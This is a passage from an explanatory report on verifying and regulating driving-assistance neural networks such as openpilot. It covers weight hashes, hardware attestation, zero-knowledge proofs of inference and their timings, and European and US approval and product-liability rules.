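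An independent assessor is only a partial remedy, because the Nimrod safety case had one and was still flawed. It helps more to pay someone to try to refute the safety case, give them the raw results, and publish the objections the developer couldn't answer. The developer can still write the first version, since nobody else knows the system well enough.

### Fixing which model the auditor tested

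A safety case or a confidential test covers one version of the model. An auditor can use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, to stop a developer from testing one model and selling another.

1. The developer runs the file of weights through a standard function such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same one.
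2. The developer publishes the code before the test, with a date.
3. The auditor calculates the code of the file under test and checks that it matches.
4. After a crash, an investigator does the same with the file from the car.

The code is public, but only the people in the clean room can see the weights. The developer can publish a hash of the weights, which takes seconds to calculate and costs practically nothing. The hash identifies only the weights file, however. It would not have revealed comma.ai's padding error, in which images were prepared differently in training and in the car, so the developer should also publish a hash of the software around the model. The developer should also name the model it intends to release before the test begins, because it could otherwise publish hashes of 20 models, test them all in private and reveal only the best result.

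Outsiders can hash openpilot's driving model without comma.ai's help because the files are public, and Git, the tool that stores the code, already identifies each version of a file by a hash. It would be more useful for comma.ai to publish a hash of the training data, labels and training code behind each release. The hash would reveal nothing about the material. If a court later ordered comma.ai to hand the material over, the court's expert could check it against the published hash to confirm that nobody had changed it after a crash.

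**Attestation** provides evidence of whether a particular car runs the model. It relies on a signing key built into a chip, where ordinary software can't read it.

1. As the device starts, each program hashes the next one before running it, and the chip stores the results.
2. The auditor sends the device a random number.
3. The chip signs the random number together with the stored hashes.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones. The random number prevents the device from replaying an old answer.

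The auditor learns which software the device started with, without seeing it. The developer needs suitable hardware and must control the whole start-up sequence. A skilled attacker with physical access to the device may still extract the key. The check also misses later changes in memory, such as the flipped bits that Zhao and colleagues used to cause collisions in simulation.

Attestation could identify openpilot forks without preventing owners from installing them. If each recording carried a signed statement of the release and driving model in use, investigators could tell forks from official software without relying on the owner's memory. People who object to being tracked could leave attestation out of their forks, but investigators could still group those crashes separately because the recordings would lack a signature.

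### Proving what a hidden network computed

After a crash, a developer with a secret model might claim that the model output a braking request. Investigators who can't run the model can't check that claim. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove that a committed model produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the weights.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash.
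2. It rewrites the network as a very long list of equations on whole numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a matrix multiplication becomes many multiply-and-add equations, while other operations need lookup tables.
3. It runs the network on the recorded images and keeps every intermediate number.
4. It produces a short proof that those hidden numbers satisfy all the equations and that the weights match the commitment.
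5. The investigator checks the proof against the commitment, the images and the claimed output.

The investigator doesn't have to check every equation. In many of these systems, the developer encodes the hidden numbers as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at no more than d points, so if the investigator picks one of p points at random, the chance of missing a false polynomial is at most

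d / p

With d = 1,000 and p = 2⁶¹, that is less than one in 10¹⁵. Extra random numbers mixed into the proof keep the weights hidden.

The calculation is slow. A driving model that runs 20 times a second has 0.05 seconds per frame, and these are some of the measured times for language models:

| Proof system | Network | Time to prove one run | Compared with 0.05 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, a language model from 2019 | 21.8 s | 436 times longer |
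| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion weights | 388 s | 7,800 times longer |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B, 13 billion weights | 803 s | 16,000 times longer |

The first row comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the second from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the third from *DiFR* (2025). Preparing the commitment for the largest model also took 986 seconds. These runs process text, and some cover many words at once, so they are only a rough guide to the overhead for one camera frame.

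Developers could use zero-knowledge proofs in crash investigations today, at least for small driving models, even though generating the proofs is far too slow to keep up with a moving car. If proving a frame takes as long as the GPT-2 run, the last 10 seconds before a crash (200 frames) would take about 73 minutes on one server. A full hour of driving (72,000 frames) would take 18 days, but an uneventful trip doesn't need a proof for every frame. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work at once, which would shorten the wait. Checking a proof is much faster than generating one, and took 2.36 seconds for Llama-2-7B.

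A faster method gives up some certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the developer commits to all of the network's internal activity in 5.8 milliseconds, and the checker later asks to see a small part of it, which takes about 12 milliseconds to check. That is fast enough for a car, though the measurements come from data-centre hardware, and each opened run produces about 1.7 megabytes of evidence. The method assumes that a model which behaves differently enough will also have measurably different internal activity, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. It should therefore catch a developer who swaps in a much cheaper model. It is less likely to catch a model altered only in how it treats stopped vans, because the two versions would probably have nearly the same internal activity on most frames.

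The same weights can also give slightly different outputs on different chips, a problem that *DiFR* tries to solve for language models. Zero-knowledge systems work with whole numbers, so the developer usually proves the output of a rounded copy of the network. An auditor then has to confirm that the copy's curvature and acceleration outputs stay close to those of the model in the car.

A proof that the committed model produced an output doesn't establish that the output was safe. If the model outputs gentle acceleration when given images of a stopped lorry, the developer can produce a valid proof that it did. The proof also takes the images as given, so someone else has to show that they came from the car's camera. Because openpilot's weights are public, an investigator can run them on the recording without needing a cryptographic proof.

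*Certified but Private* (2026) puts the bound calculation from formal verification inside a zero-knowledge proof, so a developer can prove that a secret network's output stays within a range for a whole set of inputs. Proving this took 45 seconds for a network with three layers of 20 neurons that reads handwritten digits, and lookup tables accounted for nearly 44 of those seconds. By comparison, the smallest steering network that Ghalan and colleagues verified had 5,152 neurons. The main obstacle is describing the set of images that contain a stopped car, which is just as hard when the weights are secret. Speed matters less, because a developer would need such a proof only once per release and could let it run for a week.

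Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. VeriDP, a system in the same overview of verifiable AI, proves that each training step followed the rules of differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. It handles networks of up to 11.2 million weights and takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core, or 4 to 98 days for a million examples. comma.ai could use a similar system to reassure customers that its model reveals little about their video. The proof wouldn't reveal a fault like the 2017 gyroscope error, because training on wrong answers can still follow the rules of differential privacy.

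### Approval before sale in Europe

European authorities approve a type of car before anyone may sell it. For driver assistance they apply UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The manufacturer gives the authority documents on the system's design and driver monitoring, the authority tests the car on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer reports on how the system performs after the sale.

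Tesla's system didn't fit the existing rules, which allow hands-free driving only on highways. It went beyond even the next set of amendments to Regulation 171, according to ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets one country provisionally approve new technology if the evidence shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require. The authority assesses the manufacturer's safety management, safety concept and simulation tools as well as the car, so the process resembles the assessment of an unpublished safety case.

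The approval took effect only in the Netherlands at first, and nearly a dozen other countries have since recognised it. EU members will vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 per cent of the population, and France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Claims Journal reports that a rejection would also cancel the national approvals. Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. In the meantime, RDW now requires monthly reports instead of yearly ones.

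Separate UN rules for cars that drive themselves without supervision require manufacturers to provide a safety case and to monitor the cars after sale. These rules don't cover Level 2 systems such as openpilot.

Regulation 171 covers openpilot's kind of driving but isn't designed for add-on systems. The approval authority approves a type of vehicle, and the applicant has to explain how the driver assistance works with that vehicle's steering, brakes and warnings. Toyota could do this for its own cars, but for every supported car comma.ai would need documents that the carmaker has no reason to share. It would also have to go back to the authority whenever a new driving model changed how the car drives, which happens several times a year.

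When an owner fits a device after buying the car, national rules on modifications apply instead. In Germany, for example, a change that is likely to endanger other road users can end a car's approval for use on public roads. Publishing the code doesn't exempt the device from these rules. It could make an inspector's job easier, but an inspector who checks cars one at a time is unlikely to examine a neural network.

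### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator checks afterwards, as RDW points out. The federal standards contain no performance test for Level 2 steering and speed control, so a developer has little to certify, and comma.ai can sell its device without prior approval. NHTSA can still investigate the device, demand documents and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect.

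NHTSA may see more than the public does, just as RDW does. It sent Tesla 21 questions about whether the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi, meets federal standards. Tesla answered, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its reply contains no information. Comma.ai could likewise ask NHTSA to keep its training records confidential, though it can't take back the code and weights it has already published.

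One advantage of the American approach is that the NTSB investigates crashes and publishes its findings, as it did for Ford's BlueCruise, which several European countries also allow on their motorways. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, ETSC complains that Europe has no equivalent body to examine either Ford's system or Tesla's.

Federal law bars carmakers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling safety equipment that a federal standard requires, but the ban doesn't cover owners working on their own cars. When automatic emergency braking becomes compulsory, an owner could disconnect it to install a driver-assistance device such as openpilot without breaking this law, but a garage could not.

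An American court can also order a company to show its code to the other side's expert under a secrecy order, as happened with Toyota's throttle software. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, would rather make this unnecessary. On the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, he proposed holding a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human one. If the car ran a red light and hit someone, the manufacturer would be liable, and nobody would have to find the faulty line of code. This would work well for a driverless taxi. At Level 2, however, the human is still legally the driver, so the victim of an openpilot crash would probably have to show that the product was defective to win a claim against comma.ai.

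### Disclosure and liability in the EU from 9 December 2026

The EU's new product liability directive makes it easier for an injured person to show a defect. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defect even if it wasn't careless, though not for purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains.

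If a car with a comma.ai device hits a stopped car in an EU country and injures its driver, that driver has to prove the injury, a defect and a causal link between them. The directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove.

1. The claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a recording in which the system never requests braking.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the material.
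3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.
5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

openpilot's public weights make the first step much easier, because the claimant's expert can run the model on the recording without asking comma.ai. The disclosure order could then reach the training records and internal tests, which outsiders have never had. With a locked model, the claimant would depend more on disclosure and on the presumption for complex products. A developer that publishes its weights therefore gives claimants a better start, which might discourage others from doing so.

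comma.ai would no doubt reply that the driver should have been watching. The court has to ask what safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account how the company presents the product, so the promise of hours without intervention could count against it. If the product was defective, the driver's inattention wouldn't reduce what comma.ai owes to a bystander. It could reduce a claim by the driver.

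The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. comma.ai probably can't rely on this exemption for openpilot, even though it gives the software away under the MIT licence. The company sells the device that runs openpilot and trains its models on video from customers' cars. The directive's introduction says that supplying software in exchange for personal data is commercial if the supplier uses the data for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. No court has ruled on the point.

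A volunteer who maintains a fork for free has a much better claim to the exemption. Someone injured by a fault the fork introduced might then have nobody to sue under the directive, although ordinary negligence law would still apply. If the fault came from comma.ai's own model or device, the claimant could try to hold comma.ai liable for that part. The court would then have to decide whose change caused the crash, and if the fault was in the network, the evidence may exist only in comma.ai's training pipeline.

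The rules may also take effect unevenly. Each country has to write the directive into national law, and claimants can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. Sweden's government was still proposing its law in mid-October (Regeringskansliet, *Stärkt skydd för den som drabbas av skador från bristfälliga produkter*, 2026). Devices sold before the start date stay under the old rules, which have no disclosure duty of this kind, unless a court decides that a later update changed them enough to make them new products. European lawmakers are also divided over whether to revive a separate set of AI liability rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

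Evidence disclosed under the directive goes to the court and the parties. If the parties settle, the public may learn nothing about the model, and the next injured person has to ask for the same records.
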